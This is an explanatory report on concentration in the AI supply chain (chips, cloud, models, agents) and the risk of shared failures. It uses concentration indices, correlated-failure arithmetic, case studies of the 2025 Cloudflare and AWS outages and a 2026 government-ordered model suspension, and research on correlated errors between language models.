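# Market concentration in general-purpose AI and the risk of single points of failure

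## The 2025 report's warning and the terms it depends on

General-purpose AI models, which competition authorities usually call foundation models, can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build products on them. A bank's fraud filter, a hospital's note-taking software and a law firm's search tool may all send requests to the same model, running in the same company's data centre.

Market concentration is the degree to which a few companies account for a market's supply. It affects prices, choice and who decides how the technology develops. A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops the whole system. Either can exist without the other, so evidence that a market has few suppliers does not show how much damage a failure would do.

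The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) combines market concentration and single points of failure in a single warning. The report surveys the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI and recommends no policies. Governments initiated it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work of 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD.

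### Four claims in five pages

The warning takes up section 2.3.3, "Market concentration and single points of failure". It contains four claims:

1. A few companies supply the leading models.
2. Organisations in critical sectors, such as finance and healthcare, build on the same few models.
3. A flaw in one of those models would therefore hit many organisations at the same time.
4. The effects could then spread further, because the sectors depend on one another.

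Most of the evidence in the section is about why a market like this one would have few suppliers. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in chips, energy, skilled staff and data. Stanford's AI Index estimates that training the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cost $930 in 2017, while training Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191.4 million in 2023. Large technology companies also already own much of the data through the platforms they run.

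Economies of scale also contribute to concentration. A developer pays for a model once, and each further query costs little. If a model costs $200 million to develop, a company with one million customers has to recover $200 from each of them, while one with 100 million customers has to recover only $2. Bengio adds a feedback loop, in which more users produce more data, which improves the next model, which attracts more users. The evidence for this loop is weaker. The two works cited for it are engineering papers on how to continue training a model on new text, and they don't show that user data keeps market leaders ahead. Efforts to help smaller firms may not change much, since large companies tend to buy the ones that grow.

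The section explains concentration but gives no market share for AI models. Its only market share is for cloud computing, the renting out of computers over the internet. The text puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 67%, while the caption to Figure 2.9 says "over ¾". The text is right. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Stays Strong in Q2* (2024) put the three at 32%, 23% and 12% of worldwide spending, which adds up to 67%. Even on a narrower definition that leaves out privately hosted cloud services, Synergy's figure was 73%, still below three quarters. The caption's error changes little, but the 67% covers all cloud spending, most of which may have nothing to do with AI.

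Bengio's 2025 report describes the dominant models as the backbone of many applications in finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, but it doesn't count the banks or hospitals that use any one of them. Its example of simultaneous failure is a scenario in which a security flaw in a dominant model exposes several financial institutions and government agencies to attack at once. The writers know of no established method for modelling the impact of single points of failure in AI, and they describe the data on where the weak spots lie as still emerging. That is a serious gap in a warning about systemic risk, and it means the danger could be larger or smaller than the warning suggests.

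The 2025 report defines market concentration as "the degree to which a small number of companies control an industry", and its definition also includes weaker competition and more control over prices and innovation. This mixes concentration with its consequences. A market with only three suppliers is concentrated even if they compete hard for every customer. It is cleaner to count the suppliers first and treat contestability (how easily new or smaller suppliers can challenge the leading ones) as a separate question.

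A single point of failure is "a part in a larger system whose failure disrupts the entire system". That part could be a company, but it could also be a model, a data center, a login service or a piece of software that several rival developers use, and market shares do not show which.

### The warning before and after 2025

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the work of 75 experts, had already made the argument in May 2024. It listed finance, cybersecurity and defence as critical sectors. The full report replaced defence with healthcare.

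The interim text had two scenarios that the full report lacks. In one, attackers flood a widely used AI service with requests, and public infrastructure that relies on the service stops working. In the other, several banks use the same model, make similar choices because of it and so destabilise the market. Every bank's system works in the second scenario, and the harm comes from the banks making similar choices. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for cases where many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or algorithms that behave alike. A related term is "correlated errors", which means that different models or users get the same cases wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent. Unfortunately, without the banking scenario, a reader of the 2025 report could easily think only of bugs and break-ins.

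Bengio's interim report also discussed how quickly AI systems and their updates reach users. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its launch, and each update to such a system reaches a very large number of people almost at once. A supplier's overnight change can therefore make a working model fail for everybody by the next day.

The second full edition has no section on market concentration or single points of failure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and kept only labour markets and human autonomy under systemic risks. A footnote gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the narrower scope leaves out, but it doesn't mention market concentration, which was also dropped. A foreword by India's technology minister still mentions "concentration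 of power" as one of the challenges under review. Bengio, Clare and colleagues did not retract the 2025 warning or add evidence from the intervening year.

Only a handful of remarks remain, in two sections. In Section 3.4, on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers, Bengio and colleagues point out that companies building on such a model inherit its flaws, and that its developer cannot make them install a fix. Section 3.5, on the resilience of society, mentions cascading effects beyond any developer's control. A cascade is a failure that spreads from one organisation to others that do not use the failed part themselves. The section gives an example from outside AI. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights continued to run late because road and rail delays kept airline staff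 from getting to work. On AI itself, Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on how it interacts with financial and healthcare systems particularly sparse, so the gap from 2025 remained a year later.

### What a concentration index measures

The standard yardstick for concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the recipe: square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. Suppose four developers hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. Then

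40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so the leader here, with 40% of sales, contributes more than half of the index. A market of *n* equal companies scores 10,000 / *n*, so a score of 3,000 corresponds to a little over three equal companies. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with very many small companies scores close to zero.

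The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the US competition agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, classifies a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger in such a market is likely to increase market power if it adds more than 100 points. A merger of the two smallest developers in the example would add 400 points, because their separate shares of 20% and 10% contribute 500 and their combined share of 30% would contribute 900. The second Trump administration's enforcers have kept these guidelines, according to the Global Legal Post.

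The HHI was designed to assess competition and works less well as a measure of exposure to failure. Suppose four developers each have 25% of the market, for an HHI of 2,500, and all rent their computers in the same data-centre region, a cluster of buildings that one cloud company runs in one area. Suppose a monopolist, with an HHI of 10,000, instead runs its model at four sites with separate power, networks and staff, any of which could carry the full load. If each region or site has an independent 1% chance of going down on a given day, the four developers all go down together on 1% of days. The monopolist loses all four sites with probability 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, so a total outage is a million times less likely under the monopoly.

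The shared region is a common dependency, meaning a supplier or component that many organisations rely on, often without knowing that the others do. A hospital that bought from two of the four developers to have a backup would have none if the region failed.

A monopoly is still vulnerable to other kinds of failure. If the monopolist sends a faulty update to all four sites in one evening, their separate power supplies won't help. Four developers with four different models would be unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day. Which market is more exposed therefore depends on the kind of failure, which the developers' HHI does not measure. Calculating the HHI for hosting as well would help a little. It would be 10,000 for the four developers, but someone would first have to find out where they all rent.

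### Ten banks and one model

The claim about simultaneous failure becomes clearer with numbers. Let ten banks each use AI for something important, and let each face a 1% chance on any given day that its AI fails. In one world the banks use ten unrelated models and the failures are independent. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is then

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

In another world all ten use one model, and when it fails they all fail. The chance of ten failures is now simply 1%.

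The expected number of failures per day is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 in both cases, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. Over a year, that comes to about 36 bank-days of failure. With independent models, these are spread over about 35 days, nearly always one bank at a time. With the shared model, they fall on three or four days, and on each of those days no bank has working AI.

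Whether that matters depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If ten banks failing together do ten times the damage of one, sharing a model doesn't change the expected harm. But customers of a single failed bank can often pay from an account elsewhere, which they can't do when every bank is down. If, for illustration, harm grows with the square of the number of banks down, the expected daily harm is about 0.11 with independent models and 1.0 with the shared one, roughly nine times as much.

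An individual bank's risk is 1% whether or not it shares a model with the others, so it has little reason to avoid the model everybody else uses, and good reason to choose it if it is also the most reliable. A shared model that failed on only 0.5% of days would halve the average number of failures but still take down all ten banks about twice a year. The remedies that Bengio discusses for single points of failure (technical standards, audits, reporting requirements) similarly make each model less likely to fail, which is useful, but they do not stop banks that share a model from failing at the same time.

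Neither world is realistic. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ per day means a wait of some 270 million billion years, and no one should believe that about ten banks that share a power grid, a few cloud companies and much of the same software. Reliability engineers met this problem with backup equipment, such as the spare pumps of a nuclear plant, which turned out to fail together far more often than multiplication predicted. Their simplest correction is the beta-factor model. It splits each unit's failures into two kinds. A fraction β comes from a common cause that takes out every unit at once, and the remainder strikes each unit independently. With a failure probability *p* for each of ten units, the chance that all ten fail is approximately

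β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)¹⁰.

For any β worth worrying about, the second term is negligible. With *p* at 1%, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that all ten fail on a given day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻²⁰ | 270 million billion years |
| 1% | 0.01% | 27 years |
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.7 years |
| 50% | 0.5% | 200 days |
| 100% | 1% | 100 days |

The expected number of failures is 0.1 in every row, apart from rounding. Almost all of the change occurs between the first row and the second. If one failure in a hundred has a common cause, an event that would never happen becomes one that a banker might see once in a career. The argument about AI therefore depends mostly on β, which can't be determined from market shares. Outage records and tests of whether different models make the same mistakes come closer to measuring it.

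The beta-factor model is crude in assuming that a common cause affects everyone or no one. Real dependencies are shared within groups. If five banks use one model and five use another, and the models fail independently, all ten banks go down on one day in 10,000, compared with one day in 100 if they all share a model. But exactly half the banks are down on nearly 2% of days, so outages affecting at least half the banks are about twice as common as with a single supplier.

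Whether a bank fails when its model fails depends on substitutability, meaning whether a user can replace a failed supplier in time and at acceptable quality. If each bank has a backup model that also fails on 1% of days, independently of the first, a bank loses both on one day in 10,000. If the switch to the backup works only nine times in ten, the bank is left without a model on about one day in 900, and most of that risk comes from failed switches rather than failures of the backup. Ten banks that all switch to the same backup at once may also overload it, so their failures would again share a common cause.

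This arithmetic does not cover the fourth claim, that effects spread further. An eleventh company that uses no AI may still be unable to pay its staff when its bank is down. If only that bank is down, the company can perhaps borrow from another for a day, but if ten banks are down it cannot, and its employees and suppliers go unpaid. Estimating this effect would require knowing who pays whom, how long the outage lasts and how much cash each company keeps in reserve.

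## How concentrated the supply of AI is

A company that uses an AI assistant depends on suppliers to design the chips, own the data centre where the chips run, train the model, and provide the finished product to users. Sometimes a single company does all four, as Google does. The first claim in Bengio's warning is that a few companies supply the leading models, but the only market share supporting it was for cloud computing. No single figure covers all four kinds of supplier, and the available figures differ in date, region and what they count.

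### Chips

Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs) in 2023, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026. Engineers first developed GPUs for computer graphics, but the chips do many calculations in parallel, which AI models also need. A 90% share alone adds 8,100 points to the HHI, so how the other companies divide the rest hardly affects the total.

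The figure is three years old, though, and it covers only GPUs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have their own AI chips, which they rent out through their clouds but don't sell. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes these chips. Counting them would lower Nvidia's share by an unknown amount. Still, Nvidia's customers can't easily leave. Its software platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips, so a developer who switches to another company's chips has to rewrite the software that controls them. Nvidia and its rival AMD also rely on companies like TSMC in Taiwan to make their chips, so the same factory can make both brands.

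Chips may pose less risk of sudden failure than you would expect from these numbers. If a chip factory burned down, models already in service would keep running, but new data centres would open late and prices would rise. A security flaw in CUDA or in a popular chip, however, could affect data centres already in use.

### Cloud computing

The OECD puts the three largest cloud companies at 74% of the world market in 2023, close to Synergy's 73% for public cloud services in 2024. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has more detailed figures. In its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), it separated raw computing (processing, storage and networking) from platform services, which customers use to build and run applications. It publishes shares only as ranges, for the UK and the European Economic Area together:

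| Share of supply in 2024 | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw computing | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% |
| Platform services | 20–30% | 10–20% | 5–10% |

Even if every share in raw computing is at the bottom of its range, the three companies alone contribute 30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825 points to the HHI, just over the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. No combination of shares within the ranges puts platform services above 1,800, given that Google is the third-largest supplier. But the smaller platform companies run their services on raw computing, as the CMA points out, so a customer who chooses one of them may still depend on Microsoft or Amazon.

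Fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider in a year. The CMA attributes this to the fees that providers charge for moving data out, technical differences between the clouds, and staff who know only one of them. Large customers are more likely to use several clouds, though they still spend most of their money with one. The 1% figure doesn't directly measure whether customers could switch, since one who has never moved might manage it in an emergency. But that customer would face the same obstacles during an outage, and would not have time to retrain staff.

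These shares are not specific to AI. The CMA found that AI had not yet materially changed competition between cloud providers, and that few customers rented AI chips, most of them model developers. The shares therefore describe the ordinary computing around an AI product, such as its database and website, better than the computers that run the model.

The CMA's investigators concluded that competition was not working well and recommended that the authority's board prioritise investigating whether to give Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services, a legal label that lets the CMA impose rules on a company. In March 2026 the board instead accepted non-binding commitments from both companies and announced an investigation into Microsoft's business software, as Tech Policy Press reported in *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*.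 The CMA opened that investigation in May. The companies promised to cut or abolish fees for customers who switch or use several clouds, and to connect their data centres directly with each other's and with Google's, according to the law firm Macfarlanes in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. By October the CMA thought further steps were possible, according to its page *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

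The CMA quantified the harm from overpayment, estimating that UK customers would lose about £500 million a year if prices were 5% too high. Resilience appeared later, as one aim of the March 2026 package, according to the technology lawyers' society SCL in *CMA to take action on business software and cloud services*. The aims of lower prices and resilience overlap here, because a customer who can cheaply keep data in a second cloud can bargain over price and also has part of a backup.

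### The ties between clouds and model developers

The leading model developers have close financial ties to the cloud companies. The CMA began examining these ties in its first report on foundation models, in September 2023, and examined them further in an update, *AI Foundation Models* (2024). It counted 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA publishes update on its initial review into AI foundation models*.

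The update describes three risks, all of which concern market power rather than a model that stops working. Wiggin explains that companies that control inputs such as computing and data could restrict rivals' access to them. According to Pinsent Masons, companies that control phones and search engines could limit users' choice of model, and partnerships could entrench companies that are already powerful. The CMA's chief executive said that the authority had started out curious and now had ["real concerns"](). The CMA then opened merger inquiries into Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection and into Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. It had closed all three inquiries by the time FTC staff published their own study in January 2025.

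The FTC ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships. According to public reports, Microsoft invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The investors received equity and, to varying degrees, a share of revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusivity. The developers must spend a large part of the money on their investor's cloud. Anthropic's 2023 contract reportedly committed it to spending $4 billion with Amazon over five years. These terms date from January 2025 at the latest, and the companies may have renegotiated them since.

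The study's most useful evidence about failure is OpenAI's switch to a new cloud provider. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving in December 2020, 17 months later. The move was planned and not urgent, so 17 months is not a good estimate of how long an emergency move would take. But an emergency move would also need spare computers. Some developers waited months for AI chips in 2023, and Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity. If a large cloud failed, its rivals might not have the capacity to run the displaced models.

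The partnerships can also protect customers if an AI developer collapses. In November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company could carry on if OpenAI disappeared overnight, because it had the necessary rights and ["the people," "the compute" and "the data"](). The partnership would not protect customers from an outage at the Microsoft data centres that ran OpenAI's models.

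FTC staff say their study is not a formal economic analysis. They calculate no market shares and leave open whether the partnerships harm competition. They mention that transport, finance and healthcare all rely on the big cloud providers, but their concerns for the future are access to chips and talent, the cost of switching, and the flow of confidential information to investors. The five commissioners voted unanimously to publish the study, though two dissented in part. Seven months later, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), still considered the study's significance uncertain under the new administration.

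### Models

Competition is much stronger among model developers. The OECD counted 9 companies developing language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of active models rose even faster, from 22 to 453, but many models can come from the same supplier.

The OECD also tracks the AI Economic Frontier, which consists of the cheapest model available each month at each level of quality. It measures quality with a weighted index of scores on standard tests. A customer who picks a model outside the frontier is paying more than necessary for that quality. Eight developers now have a model on the frontier, compared with two about three years ago, and they typically stay there for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

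This is good evidence of rivalry, but it doesn't mean that a customer can choose between eight equivalent suppliers. A mediocre model can be on the frontier if no equally good model is cheaper, and a hospital that needs the best available model has fewer options. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that training a leading model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026, and few of the 47 developers can be spending that much. Falling prices are also ambiguous evidence, since even a monopolist usually charges less when its costs fall. The rapid turnover is stronger evidence of rivalry, because companies with a secure lead don't lose it every few months.

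The technology industry draws a more optimistic conclusion from similar evidence. CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026) is a study by the consultancy RBB Economics for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. It argues that prices are falling fast, rivals keep overtaking the leaders, and start-ups win most of the new revenue from applications. RBB finds this consistent with effective competition and prefers vigilance to broad regulation in advance.

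The association has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its points about prices and turnover agree with the OECD's data. Its point about start-ups is weaker as an answer to Bengio. If a hundred new companies sell applications that all send their requests to the same model, the market for applications is competitive, but a fault in the model still reaches every customer.

The OECD calls the model market highly oligopolistic and expects the risks to competition to grow. For example, cloud companies could favour their own models, or developers could reserve their most capable ones for selected customers. The OECD also briefly considers resilience, warning that countries that import their AI become more exposed to service disruptions and export controls. Most countries are in this position, because nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China.

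### Assistants and agents

A market with 47 developers can still be concentrated in a few of them. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, the French competition authority's study of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with some autonomy), reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market in May 2026. Three companies with a combined 84% contribute the least to the HHI when their shares are equal, and even then they contribute 3 × 28² = 2,352 points. If 44 small rivals shared the remaining 16% equally, they would add about 6 points.

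The Autorité de la concurrence dealt with the upstream part of generative AI in an earlier opinion, 24-A-05, and its new opinion deals with how the products reach users. The authority describes agents that are turning into platforms, where people find information and use other companies' services without leaving. It also ran an experiment with two agents to see how they refer to their sources when they recommend products. The results matter a great deal to shops that the agents never mention, but the experiment did not test reliability. The opinion is advisory, so it doesn't oblige the three companies to do anything.

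Brand names make this layer look more varied than it is. FTC staff cite reports that Apple was adding OpenAI's technology to Siri and that Amazon was rebuilding Alexa around Anthropic's, so neither assistant would rely only on its owner's models. Microsoft can put its Copilot assistant into programs that office staff already have open all day, such as Word and Teams. In its *Proposed decision* (2026), the CMA proposes giving Microsoft strategic market status for its business software and says it must decide by 13 February 2027.

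### Why the shares disagree

An AI company's market share depends heavily on what one counts. Stefan Thomas, a law professor at the University of Tübingen, examines four measures in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (2026): revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of a word. Thomas argues that companies deploy models in so many ways that it is difficult to find comparable data that cover the whole market.

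Each measure leaves something out. Revenue excludes people who use a free chatbot and companies that run a downloaded model on their own computers. Token counts give each word of a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as each word of a hospital's records. Web traffic counts visits to a chatbot's site but not use by a bank whose software contacts the model directly. Downloads cover only open-weight models and don't show how many people each download serves, which may be none or a million.

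Estimates of the share of open-weight models can vary widely. Several come from gateways, services that pass a customer's requests on to many developers' models. *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (Constellation Research) and *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) report on a gateway run by the software company Vercel. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), uses data from another gateway, OpenRouter. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (Open Source Initiative) includes broader estimates from Mozilla.

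| What the figure counts | Open-weight share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens at Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Constellation Research |
| Tokens at Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | Kitson |
| Tokens at OpenRouter, one week in mid-2026 | 69% | Tunguz |
| Tokens, Mozilla's estimate, 2026 | 20% | Open Source Initiative |
| Revenue, Mozilla's estimate, 2026 | 4% | Open Source Initiative |

Mozilla's two figures can both be right: if open-weight models process 20% of the tokens for 4% of the revenue, other models earn six times as much per token. The gateways probably overstate the open-weight share, since they attract customers who shop around, while a bank that contracts directly with OpenAI never appears in their data. Constellation Research warns against treating one gateway as the market. Lambert, who compiles such data for a living, calls all the available measurements of open-model adoption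 "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

Competition lawyers normally define a market, calculate shares, and then judge whether anyone has too much power. Thomas argues that without usable shares, these steps merge into a single analysis of how competition actually works. He wants more empirical research, especially surveys. Surveys would also help assess the risk of failure if they covered where each organisation's model runs and what the organisation would do without it, since even perfect revenue shares don't show this.

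With these reservations, "concentrated" is a fair description of chips and raw cloud computing, and of agents if the French figure is roughly right. Whether it describes models depends on how the word is defined. Many companies can supply a decent model and the leader keeps changing, but a few companies may still account for most use. Model developers also rely on the concentrated chip and cloud markets, so a customer who switches developers may still depend on the same cloud and the same make of chip.

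## How one failure can reach many users

A shared AI supplier can harm its users by going down, or by staying up and giving all of them the same wrong answer. People notice an outage within minutes, but a shared error can last for months because monitors still show the service working. A hospital can add a second vendor to protect against outages, but that vendor may make the same mistakes as the first, so the evidence on outages and the evidence on errors should be considered separately.

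### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare (2025) described in an incident report how its network failed on 18 November 2025. The company keeps copies of websites in data centres around the world and filters their traffic. The filter includes a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file listing the traits, or "features", it should look at. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to every machine in its network.

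The failure took these steps (times in UTC):

1. At 11:05 engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that builds the file began to return duplicate features.
2. The file normally held about 60 features. It now held more than 200, the most that the software on Cloudflare's machines could accept.
3. By 11:28 the software was crashing, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.
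4. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file was good or bad by chance. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers suspected an attack.
5. At 14:24 they stopped sending out new files, and by 14:30 an old file had most traffic flowing. The last services recovered at 17:06.

A Cloudflare outage in 2025 took down OpenAI's ChatGPT and its video app Sora, and reportedly disrupted Claude, the shopping platform Shopify and the website of New Jersey's public transport system (SiliconANGLE, *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline*, 2025). The models were probably still working, but users couldn't reach them. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals with separate models, and no measure of concentration among model developers would have shown that both relied on Cloudflare. A company that paid for ChatGPT and Claude so that one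 could replace the other may have lost access to both.

Nobody seems to have counted what users switched to. The security news site Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organisations, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved online services, which managers would not need to ask if they had planned a fallback.

The bad file caused an outage for some Cloudflare customers. Others were still on an older version of the software, which did not crash but wrongly gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had set it to block bots therefore turned away real visitors.

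### How far an outage spreads

Amazon had a longer outage a month earlier, on the night of 19 October, in Northern Virginia, one of the regions where its cloud business, AWS, runs data centres. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) has more on people who were not Amazon's customers. DynamoDB is a database where many of Amazon's other services store data. That night it lost its entry in the internet's address system, so other systems could not find it.

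Amazon runs three copies of the program that updates these addresses so that one can fail harmlessly, but two of the copies interfered with each other and caused the failure. One ran very late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left no address at all.

DynamoDB recovered in under three hours, but the whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. The system that manages Amazon's servers had to re-register a huge number of them at once, fell behind and stalled until engineers restarted parts of it.

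The harm spread beyond Amazon's own customers. Some companies run their call centres on Amazon's software, and people who rang them got busy tones, error messages or silence. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). In these cascades the harm passed one step, from Amazon's customers to their own customers, and neither account traces it further. Preparation also made a large difference. Servers that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those, although the copies were not fully up to date.

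Outages that happen close together can have separate causes. During the Cloudflare failure, the company's status page also went down, even though it runs on other companies' computers. This was a coincidence, but it strengthened the engineers' mistaken belief that the company was under attack. Several outages in the same week are poor evidence of a single point of failure until someone has traced them to the same fault.

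### A withdrawal by government order

Users can also lose access to a model while every server is working. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest and most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the reason to be that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem minor but complied. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company argued that it had to disable the models for everyone (Fortune, 2026).

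All users lost access to Fable 5. Mythos 5 had been open only to partners in Glasswing, Anthropic's project for finding software flaws, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In a 30 June post quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. The models had been unavailable for 19 days.

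The obvious replacement was Claude Opus 4.8, a less powerful Anthropic model that the order did not cover, so customers could switch without finding a new supplier. Anthropic's statement doesn't say how many did so or how many went to a competitor, and none of these accounts describes harm beyond the direct users. But the two models had come out three days before the order, according to Asia Times. Few customers could have rebuilt an important process around them in that time, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if customers lost a model they had relied on for a year.

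Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows that some common causes are legal rather than technical. A developer could run a model in ten data centres with separate power supplies, and one government letter could still make it unavailable from all ten. The OECD's warning about export controls concerned countries that import their AI, but American customers lost access to these models too. That might not happen again, because a developer that had controls based on users' nationality could cut off only foreign users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need such controls.

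Customers can't easily judge how likely another withdrawal is. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the government's new arrangements for AI models as a de facto licensing system. As of October, the administration had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered.

### How a better algorithm can produce worse decisions

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it is working normally. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's staff. The two staffs make independent mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

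Suppose, as a simple case, that one candidate is outstanding and all the others are equally ordinary. Each firm's staff put the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. Otherwise the candidate ends up at the bottom of the list. The chances of hiring this person are then:

| Methods used | Each firm's chance | Chance that one of them succeeds |
|---|---|---|
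| Both use their own staff | 42% | 84% |
| One uses the algorithm, the other its staff | 56% with the algorithm, 36% with staff | 92% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 80% |

Using the algorithm raises a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate from 42% to 56% if its rival uses staff, and from 36% to 40% if its rival uses the algorithm too. So both firms choose it, and each ends up with a 40% chance instead of the 42% it would have had if both had used staff. With a shared ranking, the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake, whereas a separate staff might have noticed the candidate the first firm missed.

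This happens only if the algorithm is more accurate than the staff, but not by too much. Below 75% accuracy, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would prefer its own staff. Above 84%, the shared algorithm would beat two independent staffs. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will produce this outcome if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

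Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that when such firms each make their best choice given what the others do, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the highest possible total. The bound holds for any number of firms, as long as each ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The researchers find this reassuring, and in the example above the loss is far smaller (80% against 92%). But the bound applies to the average quality of decisions and doesn't limit the damage from a security flaw that hits every firm on the same day.

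### Do different models make different mistakes?

Firms that buy from different vendors get different rankings, which should help if the vendors' models err on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Hugging Face and Stanford's Helm. For every pair of models, they looked only at the questions that both had got wrong. The models picked the same wrong answer far more often than they would have by choosing among the wrong answers at random.

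| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random choice | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if both models come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

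When two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a company or architecture. The same is true if both are very accurate, which is more worrying because customers look for accuracy. On Helm, choosing two very accurate models raises this overlap about six times as much as choosing two from the same company. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

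In a third test, 20 models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The models' departures from human ratings were also correlated, at about 0.65 for typical pairs of models from different companies.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found something similar in forecasting. Spiro asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That number is hard to interpret because two forecasters' errors can be correlated even when neither has made a mistake. For example, if both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be perfectly correlated, since both forecasts are always off by the same amount. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had reached human forecasters on the website Metaculus and found none, but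 his test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated.

### The dispute over the baseline

The coin example is a special case of a broader objection. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that nobody can say models agree too much without first deciding how much agreement to expect. Garg also worked on the study of correlated errors and Raghavan on the hiring model, so the paper partly criticizes their own earlier work.

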